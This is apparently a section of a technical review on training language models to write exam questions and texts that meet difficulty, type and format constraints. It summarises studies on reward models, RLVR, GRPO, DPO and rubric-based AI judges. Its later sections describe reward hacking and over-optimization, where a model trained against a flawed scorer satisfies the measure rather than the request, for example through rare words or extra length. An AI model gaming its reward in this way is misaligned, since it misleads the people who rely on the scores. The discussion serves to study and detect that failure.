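An older project, *From Tarzan to Tolkien* (Malik, Mayhew and colleagues, 2024), used human labels to build the reward. The researchers wanted models to write short stories at a requested CEFR level, given a plot summary. They fitted a linear regression to about 2,700 English texts that already had CEFR labels, many assigned by people and some by a paid automatic service. The regression predicts a level from 1 (A1) to 6 (C2) using features such as word frequency, sentence length and grammatical structure. The researchers measured adherence by control error, the squared difference between the predicted and requested levels.

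GPT-4's stories had an average control error of 3.66 when the prompt did not specify a level. Naming the level reduced the error to 0.57, and describing the level reduced it to 0.39. The best prompt, which described all six levels and included an example text at the requested one, reduced it to 0.28. Llama 2 7B did much worse, with an error of 1.53 on its best prompt.

The researchers then had GPT-4 write 2,000 stories using the 0.39 prompt and fine-tuned two small models on them. After this SFT stage, the error was 0.81 for Llama 2 7B and 0.69 for Mistral 7B. They continued with PPO, using the negative of the control error as the reward. This halved Llama 2's error to 0.39, but Mistral's fell only to 0.60. Each Mistral figure has a standard error of 0.05, so that drop could be due to chance. The training examples came from GPT-4 and the reward came from a program fitted largely to human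 labels, so no person judged a story during training.

The resulting Llama 2 model, CaLM, matched GPT-4 using the prompt that produced its training examples, but not GPT-4 using the best prompt. Its main advantage was efficiency, since the researchers estimated that GPT-4 needed at least 25 times as much computation per token. An error of 0.39 means a typical miss of about 0.6 of a level, compared with 0.9 after SFT alone. PPO was unstable, and training for too long produced repetition or nonsense.

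Generating three stories for each request and keeping the one with the lowest control error reduced CaLM's error to 0.15. But the same scorer was used for the training reward, the selection and the final measurement. Selecting stories by this score lowers the measured error even where the scorer is wrong about a text's level, so the 0.15 figure is weaker evidence of control over level than it appears.

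Malik and colleagues checked the scorer with 13 volunteers, recruited from their peers and colleagues, who rated stories without knowing which model had written them. CaLM scored 4.7 out of 5 for following the plot and 4.3 for its use of English, compared with 4.8 and 4.6 for GPT-4 with the 0.39 prompt. Volunteers also picked the more challenging story from pairs written by CaLM. The further apart the two stories' scores were, the more often volunteers agreed with the scorer's ranking. The researchers concluded that people would barely notice improvements in control error below about 0.25.

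This supports the scorer's ranking of stories but not the levels it assigns. If every story were one level too hard, the volunteers could still have put them in the right order. The volunteers also weren't language learners, the intended readers. Even the labelled texts' levels are uncertain. Scorers fitted to one collection predicted the labels in others less well, probably because the labellers had interpreted the levels differently. A second scorer, fitted with another collection included, agreed closely with the original (a correlation of 0.977), but the researchers compared the two on GPT-4's stories. A more demanding check would use stories from CaLM, which had been trained with PPO to satisfy the original scorer.

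A reward model can also fail to measure difficulty at all. Huang, Jiang and Xiao (2025), in *Generating Reading Comprehension Exercises with Large Language Models for Educational Applications*, fine-tuned models on 24,636 RACE exercises, with requests that specified conditions such as theme, length and difficulty. For PPO, they trained a reward model on 437 pairs of texts that nobody had rated. The preferred text in each pair came from a Chinese university or postgraduate entrance exam, and the rejected one from DeepSeek-R1. A reward model can learn from such pairs to distinguish exam material from AI text without learning whether a text matches the requested difficulty.

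The evaluation measured overlap with reference texts, fluency and performance on reasoning benchmarks, but it didn't measure difficulty either. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved most clearly in fluency, with perplexity (lower is better) falling from 20.7 to 10.8. Its four overlap scores changed by between −0.4 and +4.1 points, and none of its reasoning scores changed by more than 2 points. Teachers can select a difficulty level in the finished system, but there is no evidence on how often its output matches that level.

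### Measured features in place of levels

CEFR levels are vague, and an AI asked to write training examples at a given level will often get the level wrong. In *Controlling Language Difficulty in Dialogues with Linguistic Features*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) addressed this by measuring the examples after the AI had written them. Their chatbot helps pupils in grades 3 to 9 practice English conversation. For each point in a conversation, the language model Qwen-plus wrote six replies, one for each CEFR level. A program then measured 11 features of each reply, such as its length, readability and share of simple words, and the researchers put these measurements in the training request. This gave them about 100,000 examples.

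If Qwen-plus wrote a difficult reply when asked for an easy one, the measurements still described the reply correctly, as control tokens do when they record an output's actual level. After SFT, the researchers used DPO on 30,000 pairs in which the rejected reply either had the wrong features or didn't suit the conversation. These labels didn't come from people either.

To measure difficulty, the researchers averaged the 11 features into a score from 0 to 1. Replies from a Qwen2.5 7B model trained on CEFR descriptions scored from 0.21 at A1 to 0.68 at C2, almost the same range as Qwen-plus, which had written its training examples. A1 and A2 replies hardly differed. Replies from the model trained on features scored from 0.10 to 0.84 after SFT and from 0.07 to 0.88 after DPO. They were also more consistent at any one setting, with a standard deviation of about 0.08, compared with 0.16 for the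 CEFR model. Most of the improvement came from the better labels, and DPO added a little.

The test favours the feature-trained model because the score consists of the same features that its requests specify. However, the score has some independent support. Three experts each compared all 4,950 possible pairs of 100 utterances, and the score correlated 0.95 with their combined ranking, slightly higher than the average correlation between two of the experts.

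Another drawback was that only 87% of replies at the easiest setting suited the conversation and carried out the set task, according to an AI judge. Some tasks are hard to carry out in a few simple words. The CEFR model reached 96% at A1, but its replies were less simple.

The publisher can make an easy improvement by labelling outputs with their measured properties. A program can measure the language of a question, but it can't easily count how many sentences of the passage a pupil has to combine, so teachers would have to supply that number.

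### Control without fine-tuning

Methods other than fine-tuning can also improve on a simple prompt. In *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025) controlled the difficulty of Japanese conversation without changing the chat model's weights. They used a method called FUDGE. For each of the 50 most likely next tokens, a small classifier estimates how likely the finished sentence is to be at the requested level. The software combines this estimate with the chat model's own score to pick the next token.

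The researchers compared FUDGE with three simpler methods, all using Qwen2.5 72B. The first was a short prompt that named the learner's level. The second was a detailed prompt with a description of the level, a sample dialogue and 100 expressions the learner knew. In the third, the model wrote five replies and a program picked the one with the fewest words above the learner's level. Six university students of Japanese, mostly beginners, had a six-turn conversation with each version. After every reply, they highlighted what they didn't understand and recorded whether they understood the overall meaning.

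| Method | Replies understood | Words not understood | Control error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 39.4% | 17.2% | 2.52 |
| Detailed prompt | 58.3% | 11.0% | 1.44 |
| Best of five replies | 58.3% | 12.1% | 2.19 |
| FUDGE | 83.3% | 8.0% | 2.03 |

The sample is small, with about 36 replies per method. FUDGE's 25-point lead over the detailed prompt has a standard error of about 10 points, and the true uncertainty is larger because each student rated several replies. Still, the judges were the learners the text was meant for, so their ratings are more relevant evidence than the ratings by colleagues in the CaLM study.

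The learners' results also raise doubts about using control error as a reward. The detailed prompt clearly did best on control error, but learners understood far fewer of its replies than FUDGE's. Control error had a correlation of only 0.40 with learners' judgements of whether they had understood. This may be partly because it penalizes text that is too easy as well as text that is too hard, while learners can understand very easy text. Jin and colleagues used a different scorer from CaLM's, for a different language, so their result doesn't show that CaLM's reward was wrong. But a publisher that trains on an automatic score should first check it with the pupils who will use the questions.

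The share of words not understood correlated much more strongly with learners' judgements, at 0.78. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the same learners highlighted the words and judged the reply, one straight after the other. A program that estimates which words a learner knows may predict these judgements less well.

More detail in a prompt doesn't always help. Rabih, Qwaider and Briscoe (2026), in *Can LLMs Control Readability?*, had GPT-4o write Arabic essays and compared about 40 features of the text with a typical profile for each CEFR level. On their similarity measure, where 1 is a perfect match, prompts that didn't mention a level scored 0.10 and prompts that named it scored 0.74. Adding instructions about sentence structure raised the score to 0.91, but requiring particular vocabulary instead lowered it to 0.65. The researchers suggest that the model built sentences around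 the required words, which made the grammar less typical of the level. (The paper's abstract credits the vocabulary lists with the best result, but its tables credit the instructions about sentence structure.)

The 0.91 probably overstates the control. The researchers took the sentence-structure instructions from the same profiles they used for scoring, and AI had written about 94% of the essays behind those profiles. They also involved no readers and averaged all the essays at a level before comparing them, which hides how much individual essays vary.

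The failure at B1 is more informative because it occurred despite these advantages. When asked for B1, GPT-4o wrote essays closer to B2, and the similarity was negative whether the prompt gave only the level or included the sentence-structure instructions. A publisher that tests only beginner and advanced requests could miss a problem like this.

### Recognizing a type and producing it

Question type has received less attention than difficulty, and one of the more promising results measures how well a model classifies questions, not how well it follows a constraint on question type. Researchers working with an introductory programming course in Taiwan fine-tuned GPT-4o on 50 questions of each of nine types, including true/false, matching, debugging and writing a full program. At least two experts had labelled each question. After fine-tuning, the model's accuracy in naming the type of a new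 question rose from 0.648 to 0.841.

The biggest gains were on debugging, code completion and full programs. GPT-4o labelled none of these correctly before fine-tuning and almost all of them correctly afterwards. Fine-tuning probably taught it how these experts used their labels, since it could likely already distinguish a debugging exercise from a multiple-choice question.

The researchers present this as a result about question generation, but in the test the model received a finished question and returned only a label. Recognition requires an estimate of $P(\text{type} \mid \text{question})$, while the teacher needs good samples from $P(\text{question} \mid \text{passage}, \text{type})$. The two are related by Bayes' rule:

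$$P(\text{question} \mid \text{passage}, \text{type}) \propto P(\text{type} \mid \text{question}, \text{passage}) \times P(\text{question} \mid \text{passage}).$$

The last factor is how likely the model is to write that question. If it hardly ever writes inference questions, being able to recognize them won't make it write more, just as many people can recognize a sonnet but can't write one.

A good recognizer can still help by filtering a model's outputs. Suppose 40% of the model's questions call for inference, and the recognizer correctly labels 84% of inference questions and 84% of the others. Then 78% of the questions it labels as inference are labeled correctly. If only 5% of the model's questions call for inference, that figure falls to 22%.

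Question types may also be easier to recognize in programming than in reading. A debugging exercise contains faulty code, and a matching exercise has two lists. But an inference question can look exactly like a question whose answer the passage states outright, so a reader has to check it against the passage. This is probably one reason GPT-4o matched the requested type of inference less than half the time in Ma and colleagues' study.

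Training on preference pairs directly changes what a model generates. *Improving Socratic Question Generation using Data Augmentation and Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a method for generating Socratic questions, which are meant to guide a student towards an answer without giving it away. The researchers had a language model deliberately write invalid questions, then used these as the rejected outputs when training another model with DPO. The rejected outputs therefore did not come from human judgments of the questions.

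The publisher could use the same method for inference questions. Its model already writes plenty of questions that can be answered from a single sentence, and these can serve as rejected outputs with almost no extra work. Teachers could then concentrate on finding or writing good inference questions to use as the chosen outputs.

### Learners' answers as feedback

There seems to be no published study in which teachers or learners rated whether generated questions matched a requested difficulty or type, and a model was then trained on those ratings and tested for adherence. Woodrow and colleagues trained a model on teaching assistants' choices, but to write comments on students' work, not questions.

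In the closest work that uses a human signal, researchers have trained models on which distractors (wrong options) students chose in multiple-choice questions. These choices relate to difficulty because every student who picks a distractor gets the question wrong. Because they are answers rather than opinions about the question, they also avoid the problem that teachers are poor judges of what students find hard.

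*Exploring Automated Distractor Generation for Math Multiple-choice Questions via Large Language Models* (2024) trained a model to predict which of two distractors more students had chosen. The model was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 74.5% when students' preference between the two differed by more than 20 percentage points, but only 6% of pairs had a gap that wide. Later that year, *Improving Automated Distractor Generation for Math Multiple-choice Questions with Overgenerate-and-rank* (2024) trained a model for the same task using DPO, with the more popular distractor as the chosen output. That model ranked 74.3% of pairs correctly when the gap was more than 10 points. It is used to rank a large set of generated distractors so that the most tempting ones can go into the question.

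*Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction* (2025) applied the idea to courses in Python, databases and machine learning, and fine-tuned both a ranker and a distractor generator. Two professors ranked 60 of the test pairs to provide a human standard for the ranker.

Sampling error accounts for some of the noise in pupils' choices. Suppose one distractor attracts 20% of all pupils and another attracts 12%. In a group of 30 pupils, the first will be more popular about 80% of the time, ignoring ties. In a group of 300, this rises to about 99%. Overall popularity also combines the choices of strong and weak pupils, who may fall for different distractors.

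These models don't learn to follow a difficulty request, either. Training always rewards the more popular distractor, so it pushes the model in only one direction, as it did when Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to write happier text. To use students' choices to teach a model to match a requested difficulty, the publisher would need to state the difficulty in the request and prefer the set of options that came closest to it. A teacher would also need to check the most popular distractors, since some will be popular because they are defensible answers.

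## Combining human judgement with automatic checks

People can't judge every question a model writes during training, so the publisher has to decide which constraints programs and other models should check.

### Which constraints to give to a program

A constraint suits a program if a few lines of code would nearly always reach the same verdict as a careful reader. For two of the teacher's constraints, these lines would do:

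```python
import re

def passes(question):
    short = len(question.split()) <= 60
    letters = re.findall(r"^([A-Z])[.)]", question, flags=re.MULTILINE)
    return short and letters == ["A", "B", "C", "D"]
```

The function passes a question that has at most 60 words and four options lettered A to D. Even with rules this simple, the publisher has to choose how to apply them. This version counts the option letters as words and fails a question whose options start with "(A)".

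An AI judge is a poor substitute for code on constraints like these. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, gave several checkers pairs of outputs and had them pick the one that followed the instruction better. When the worse output broke a constraint on length, format or keywords, code picked correctly 60.6% of the time and the reasoning model QwQ-32B 31.5%. When it broke a constraint on style or content, code scored 13.2% and QwQ 48.1%. (The scores can fall below 50% presumably because a checker that gives both outputs the same verdict hasn't picked one.)

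Code can't check many of the criteria people care about. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) split the guidelines for rating summaries, medical answers and conversations into 75 criteria. They had a model look for any that one of four simple programs could check, and it found none. A larger set of programs might have covered a few, but the publisher should expect that simple programs can't check "requires an inference" or "exactly one correct answer" either.

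### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

RLVR uses the program's verdict as the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open models of the same name, introduced the method for mathematics and for constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues later extended the part on constraints, roughly as follows:

1. A person writes a template for each type of constraint, such as "at most N sentences", and a function that checks it.
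2. Software takes an ordinary request and attaches one or more constraints, using a list of conflicts to avoid impossible combinations.
3. The model writes 16 outputs for the request.
4. The functions check each output, and its reward is a weighted count of the constraints it meets.
5. GRPO makes the outputs with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

Nobody reads or compares the outputs. Most of these experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts, and 2,000 training steps took about a day on eight processors.

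In its standard form, GRPO divides each output's lead over the group average by the spread of the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for output $i$ and $A_i$ is the size and direction of the push it gets. Suppose the teacher's request has three verifiable constraints (the word limit, the lettered options and a required keyword) and the model writes four questions. The publisher could give one point per constraint, or a single point for meeting all three:

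| Constraints met | Reward, one point each | Push | Reward, all or nothing | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | +1.41 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 1 | 1 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.58 |

Scoring one point per constraint gives the two near misses no push, while all-or-nothing scoring gives them the same negative push as the worst question. But if the first question had also missed a constraint, only per-constraint scoring would still separate the questions.

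A larger group makes it less likely that every output fails. If the model meets every constraint on 5% of attempts, a group of 16 contains at least one success 56% of the time. At 1% that falls to 15%.

### The stages of Tulu 3

The 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model shows how much each kind of training can improve scores on IFEval, which tests 25 types of checkable constraints. The last row shows the extended RLVR by Pyatkin and colleagues, which started from the DPO model rather than the original release.

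| Stage | Source of the signal | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Example outputs; GPT-4o wrote the targeted constraint examples | 72.8 |
| DPO | 271,409 preference pairs made with GPT-4o | 81.1 |
| Original RLVR | Programs | 82.4 |
| RLVR for constraints | Programs | 92.2 |

People labelled none of the pairs used for DPO, so the gain from DPO is not an effect of human preferences. For most prompts, four models each wrote a response, and GPT-4o rated every response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average became the chosen output, and a random lower-rated one became the rejected output. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) estimates that GPT-4o's ratings cost about $10,000, or roughly four cents a prompt. People contributed earlier, by writing many of the prompts, some of the SFT responses, and the 33 sample instructions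 that GPT-4o used as examples when writing new ones.

In Tulu 3, GPT-4o's ratings were a weak guide to adherence. Of the chosen outputs in more than 66,000 pairs, only about 26,000 passed constraint-checking programs. The ratings were averaged over four qualities, only one of which was adherence, and GPT-4o may also have miscounted words or missed keywords. Adding the 26,000 verified pairs to training raised the IFEval score by only about 1 point. A different set of nearly 20,000 pairs helped more. To make these, GPT-4o loosened one constraint in a request, and the response to the loosened request became the rejected output for the original. This method is close to the advice to build pairs that differ mainly in the constraint.

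The original RLVR stage added 1.3 points and the later one 11.1. For the later stage, Pyatkin and colleagues used several times as many constraint prompts, 29 additional constraint types, and GRPO in place of PPO, so the table can't show which change mattered most. The table also measures practised skills, since the training data covered IFEval's 25 constraint types from the SFT stage onwards.

### DPO and GRPO on the same prompts

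Programs can label preference pairs as well as supply rewards, so the stage scores don't show whether GRPO was the better method or just had better labels. Pyatkin and colleagues tested this by training with GRPO and DPO on the same 31,751 prompts and using the same functions to check the outputs. For DPO, five other models answered the prompts, and each preference pair contained one output that met every constraint and one that broke at least one. The second test, IFBench, consists of constraint types that weren't in the training data.

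| Starting model | Further training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO model | DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| DPO model | GRPO | 89.7 | 30.6 |
| SFT model | DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| SFT model | GRPO | 85.8 | 28.6 |

The DPO model's IFEval score was lower after more DPO than the 81.1 reported before, but the extra training may not have made the model worse. The Tulu 3 developers measured the earlier score with a more lenient check than this comparison used.

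The most likely reason for the 10-point gap on IFEval is that GRPO trains on the mistakes the model currently makes. If the model tends to run three words over a limit, some of its 16 attempts will be over and some under, and the update favours the ones under. The DPO pairs contain other models' mistakes, which this model might never make. The two outputs in a pair can also come from different models, so they may differ in many ways besides whether they meet the constraint.

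Neither advantage helps much on IFBench. GRPO had corrected the model's errors on the constraint types it practised, but this doesn't teach the model how to meet a type it has never seen. The measured gap of 1.3 points is also too small to interpret, because it amounts to four of IFBench's 300 prompts, compared with a gap of about 54 of 541 prompts on IFEval.

The design of the comparison may also have lowered GRPO's score on IFBench. DPO needs a compliant output for every prompt, and the five models met all the constraints on only 6% to 26% of prompts, mostly the same easy ones. Of the fully compliant outputs, 54% were for prompts with a single constraint and only 2% for prompts with five. Because both methods used the same prompts, GRPO also trained mainly on easy ones, although it doesn't need a compliant output to start from. In the full RLVR run, which didn't have this restriction, the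 DPO model reached 44.6 on IFBench.

This makes GRPO the better choice for the publisher's word limits and lettered options. It provides little evidence about difficulty, for which no function can supply an exact reward.

### Rubrics as rewards

For judged constraints, a language model can take the program's place if it has a rubric to work from. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which each request has its own criteria and each criterion has a weight, positive for something the output should do and negative for something it shouldn't. With only positive weights, the reward is

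$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $v_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the output meets it and 0 if not. Suppose the publisher gives "needs facts from two sentences" and "has exactly one correct option" a weight of 3 each, and "every wrong option is plausible" a weight of 1. A question that fails only on the single correct option scores 4 out of 7, or 0.57, though no teacher could use it.

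An all-or-nothing reward avoids this, and He and colleagues found that it worked better on average, but their results varied a lot by type of request. On single requests with six or more instructions, Llama 4 Maverick fully complied 60.7% of the time before training, 66.4% after training with the all-or-nothing reward, and 49.8% after training with partial credit. On instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, partial credit did better, at 64.4% against 56.4% for the all-or-nothing reward. The publisher's requests are more like the single requests with many instructions.

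Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with the kind of model test makers use for exam questions. It treats each criterion as a question and the output as a pupil, and gives more weight to criteria that better separate good outputs from bad ones. On hard criteria in medicine and science, this gained 2.8 to 5.6 points over ordinary GRPO. The method assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality, which is doubtful for exam questions, since a question can be hard because two of its options are defensible.

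Peng and colleagues combined code with an AI judge in a method called VerIF. They started from 25,000 existing instructions and responses, and had Llama 3.1 70B list constraints that each response already met, which kept the constraints realistic. This produced about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints. Code checked length, format and keywords, while QwQ-32B checked everything else in one pass. Each checker gave a 1 only if the output met all of its constraints, and the reward was the average of the two. They trained the Tulu 3 SFT model with GRPO and tested it on IFEval and on CFBench, which covers a wider range of constraints:

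| Checker used in training | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.4 | 63 |
| Code only, for the constraints it can check | 74.7 | 59 |
| QwQ for all constraints | 81.7 | 70 |
| Code and QwQ | 84.5 | 72 |

The second row shows the risk of training only on constraints that a program can check. About 78% of the constraints in the data needed judgement, and a model with no reward for meeting them scored slightly worse on CFBench than before training. The quality of the judge mattered too. When Qwen2.5 72B, a larger model that doesn't reason at length, replaced QwQ as the judge, the IFEval score fell to 76.9.

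### Judges that learn from people

VerIF used no human verdicts. He and colleagues used expert input both to generate rubrics and to train the verifier. Experts wrote rubrics for thousands of prompts, and a model fine-tuned on these then wrote the rubrics for reinforcement learning. Its overlap with expert rubrics rose from an F1 score of 0.639 to 0.790. The verifier first learned to imitate experts' yes-or-no verdicts and the reasons they gave. It was then trained with a reward equal to the share of its verdicts that matched the experts'. This second stage is a form of RLVR that treats the experts' labels as the correct answers.

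Researchers can also extract criteria from comments people have already written. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the human critiques in the HelpSteer3 data. DeepSeek V3 turned each critique into yes-or-no statements, such as "includes inline comments" with the answer "no", and had to quote the words that supported each one. The researchers kept a statement only if the other annotators had said something similar about the same response, which cut 1.2 million statements to about 100,000. Three volunteers then checked 126 of these. Their majority verdict supported 88.9%, although they agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of 0.447).

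A reward model trained on these statements takes a criterion as part of its input, so the publisher could use it to check whether a question "needs facts from two sentences". It outperformed a Bradley-Terry model trained on matched data. But the most common criteria in its training data were clarity, accuracy and relevance, so it may be unreliable on inference questions. The teachers' own comments, such as "too easy, the first sentence gives the answer", would be better training data.

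### How often judges agree with people

The best judge in *QUBRIC* (2026), a study of rubric-based training, agreed with human annotators on 86% of 100 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.70, while other judges agreed on as few as 75%. These figures may overstate agreement, because the annotators could see the judges' verdicts and reasoning before giving their own. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average difference of 0.095 between a judge's scores and human scores on a scale from 0 to 1, but the human scores came from two of the paper's authors and the sample covered only 24 evaluation steps.

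A judge with this many errors can still train a model. Suppose 10% of the model's questions are hard, and the judge passes 90% of the hard questions and 20% of the easy ones. Two-thirds of the questions it passes are easy, but training still favours hard questions. The average reward is 0.27, so GRPO without division by the spread gives a hard question an average push of +0.63 and an easy one −0.07, compared with +0.90 and −0.10 under a perfect judge. As with human raters, random errors slow training without reversing it, but consistent errors can change what the model learns.

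That may be why studies disagree about how much the choice of judge matters. In *QUBRIC*, training with a smaller, 32-billion-parameter judge gave essentially the same results. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained one small model with five different judges on medical and science questions and got substantially different scores. Averaging the judges' scores didn't beat the best single judge, but giving more weight to confident judges and leaving out responses on which the judges strongly disagreed did.

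Agreement among judges doesn't prove that they are right. Han and Kim had a model rewrite the rubric clauses on which five AI judges disagreed most, without using human labels. For news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with human experts changed by −0.007, indistinguishable from zero. On medical answers and conversations, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

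### What people still have to do

Tulu 3 improved at following constraints without human preference labels, and so did the models trained with VerIF. To check the word limit and the lettered options, the publisher needs no teachers beyond someone to write the function and test it on a few unusual cases. Peng and colleagues had a model write the checking code, reviewed it by hand and found almost no errors.

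Someone still has to choose what to check, and the easiest constraints to check may not be the ones users need. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that some of their constraints seem contrived because they included only verifiable ones. A publisher that chose the easiest checks would reward questions with a low Flesch-Kincaid grade without considering whether pupils find them hard.

People also still need to write at least part of the rubric. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of responses, many chosen because the worse response was longer or looked more polished. AI judges that wrote their own rubrics agreed with human preferences on 47% to 60% of the pairs. The same judges reached 73% to 85% with rubrics that experts wrote from the instruction alone. Sampling more AI-written rubrics barely helped, but two criteria from a human rubric raised Gemini 3 Flash's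 agreement to 75.4%.

The advantage is smaller for explicit constraints. On the instruction-following pairs, expert rubrics raised Gemini 3 Flash from 74.2% to 85.5% and DeepSeek V3.2 from 62.9% to 71.0%. A model can copy "four options" from the request into a rubric, but for "hard" it has to work out what makes a question hard for ten-year-olds. Teachers may be able to revise AI-written rubrics instead of writing their own from scratch. In *RUBAS* (2026), which covers training AI agents to act safely, rubrics revised by people produced broadly similar scores to the AI-written versions but were stricter, mainly because people had tightened vague or permissive criteria.

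A judge with a good rubric can still reach the wrong verdict. Zhang and colleagues describe a judge that correctly noted that a response lacked the complete code the rubric required, but preferred it anyway because its explanation was better. Having the judge give a separate verdict on each criterion, then combining the verdicts in software, would prevent this mistake.

The only way to find the remaining mistakes is to compare the judge's verdicts with people's. A random sample of 100 responses contains too few violations if most of the responses are fine. If 15 break a constraint and the judge catches 12, its true detection rate could be from about 55% to 93%. With 100 violations and 80 caught, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. Developers can find violations faster by sampling where they are common, such as outputs from an early version of the model. They should also test the judge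 on outputs from later versions, because training changes the mistakes the model makes, and the judge may miss the new ones.

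## When the model satisfies the measure but not the request

A judge can agree with teachers about most questions when training starts but about far fewer when it ends. Training makes high-scoring questions more likely, and some questions score highly only because the judge is wrong about them. Even a perfect check can cause problems if it covers only part of what the teacher wants. Both problems can affect constraints the model has practised throughout training.

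### Over-optimization of a reward model

Suppose the publisher's reward model has learned from teachers' comparisons that hard questions tend to contain rare words. Training against it helps at first, because the higher-scoring questions also tend to require more thought. Later, just using rarer words becomes the easiest way to raise the score, and the model writes questions like "Wherefore do catadromous anguillids forgo sustenance?", which get worse even as the reward keeps rising.

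In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers, who would have cost too much, and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 comparisons labelled by the large one. When they optimized a language model's outputs against a smaller reward model, the large model's score for those outputs rose at first and then fell.

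They measured how far the outputs had moved from the starting model's by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence (the average of the log ratio that PPO penalizes). The true score followed one formula for best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ outputs, and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

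Here $\alpha$ reflects the early gains and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the reward model's errors cancel them. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the true score for best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = 2$, reached by keeping the best of about 150 questions. Keeping the best of 22,000 ($d = 3$) would lower the true score from 1 to 0.75.

Random errors in the reward model would normally slow the rise without reversing it, so the fall must come from another kind of error, such as a rule about rare words that works on ordinary questions but fails on strange ones.

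In these experiments, the penalty for drifting from the starting model acted like stopping training early. It didn't raise the true score the model reached at a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than guessing. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same ones four times made no difference.

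*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimization even in DPO and similar methods, which leave out the reward model. The formula that describes over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4.

More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given number of comparisons can support. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

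$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}.$$

Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, further optimization gains little and may do harm. If the improvement were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 2,000 comparisons to 20,000 would raise it by only about 14%. The formula closely fitted experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, but a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing outputs instead of training a model. The formula is a good reason to expect diminishing returns from more labels, but not a sound basis for the publisher to set a precise stopping point.

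Teachers can detect over-optimization by checking new questions from each version of the model. If the reward rises while the teachers' marks fall, the publisher should go back to an earlier version. With a sample of 100 questions, the pass rate has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so small declines will be hard to see. New comparisons between the current model's questions can then correct the reward model where it is failing. The publisher can also train several reward models and combine their scores cautiously. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which such methods reduced over-optimization, though one found that they don't eliminate it.

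### Length bias

People tend to prefer longer answers, so training on their preferences can work against a length limit. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, examined how much of the improvement from PPO was really an increase in length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences, only one of which came from hired raters:

| Source of preferences | Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length | How often the preferred answer was the longer one |
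|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters (WebGPT) | 100, 230 | 2% | 56% |
| Votes on a technical question site | 203, 257 | 53% | 60% |
| AI-written good and bad replies | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% |

For the third column, the researchers compared rewards only between outputs of similar length. The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few outputs from before and after training were similar in length. With a stronger drift penalty, more of them were, and the share was 15%.

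The last column shows that human raters had only a slight preference for length, but the reward model learned a strong one. Its scores for WebGPT answers correlated with length at 0.72. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models had low confidence on most pairs, and that their confident predictions mostly followed length, including when they were wrong. Accuracy and relevance are harder to learn than length, and difficulty probably is too, so a reward model trained on teachers' overall preferences may well reward long questions.

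The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the SFT model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. Any length bias in the judges can't fully explain this result, because the length-trained model's answers averaged only 118 tokens, while choosing the longest of eight SFT answers (141 tokens on average) won just 48% of the time. Training on length alone must have changed the answers in other ways.

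No single remedy worked on all three datasets. One was to balance the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. This worked well for the technical questions, where answers became shorter and AI judges preferred them to those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation with length but left the reward model barely better than guessing, at 52.6% accuracy. Penalizing length during PPO often stopped the reward from improving.

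In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) put a length limit in the request and trained the model to follow it, rather than looking for one correct length. They started with 3,200 pairs of answers that people had ranked. After excluding pairs of nearly equal length, they found that people had preferred the longer answer 64% of the time. They then made two new training examples from each remaining pair.

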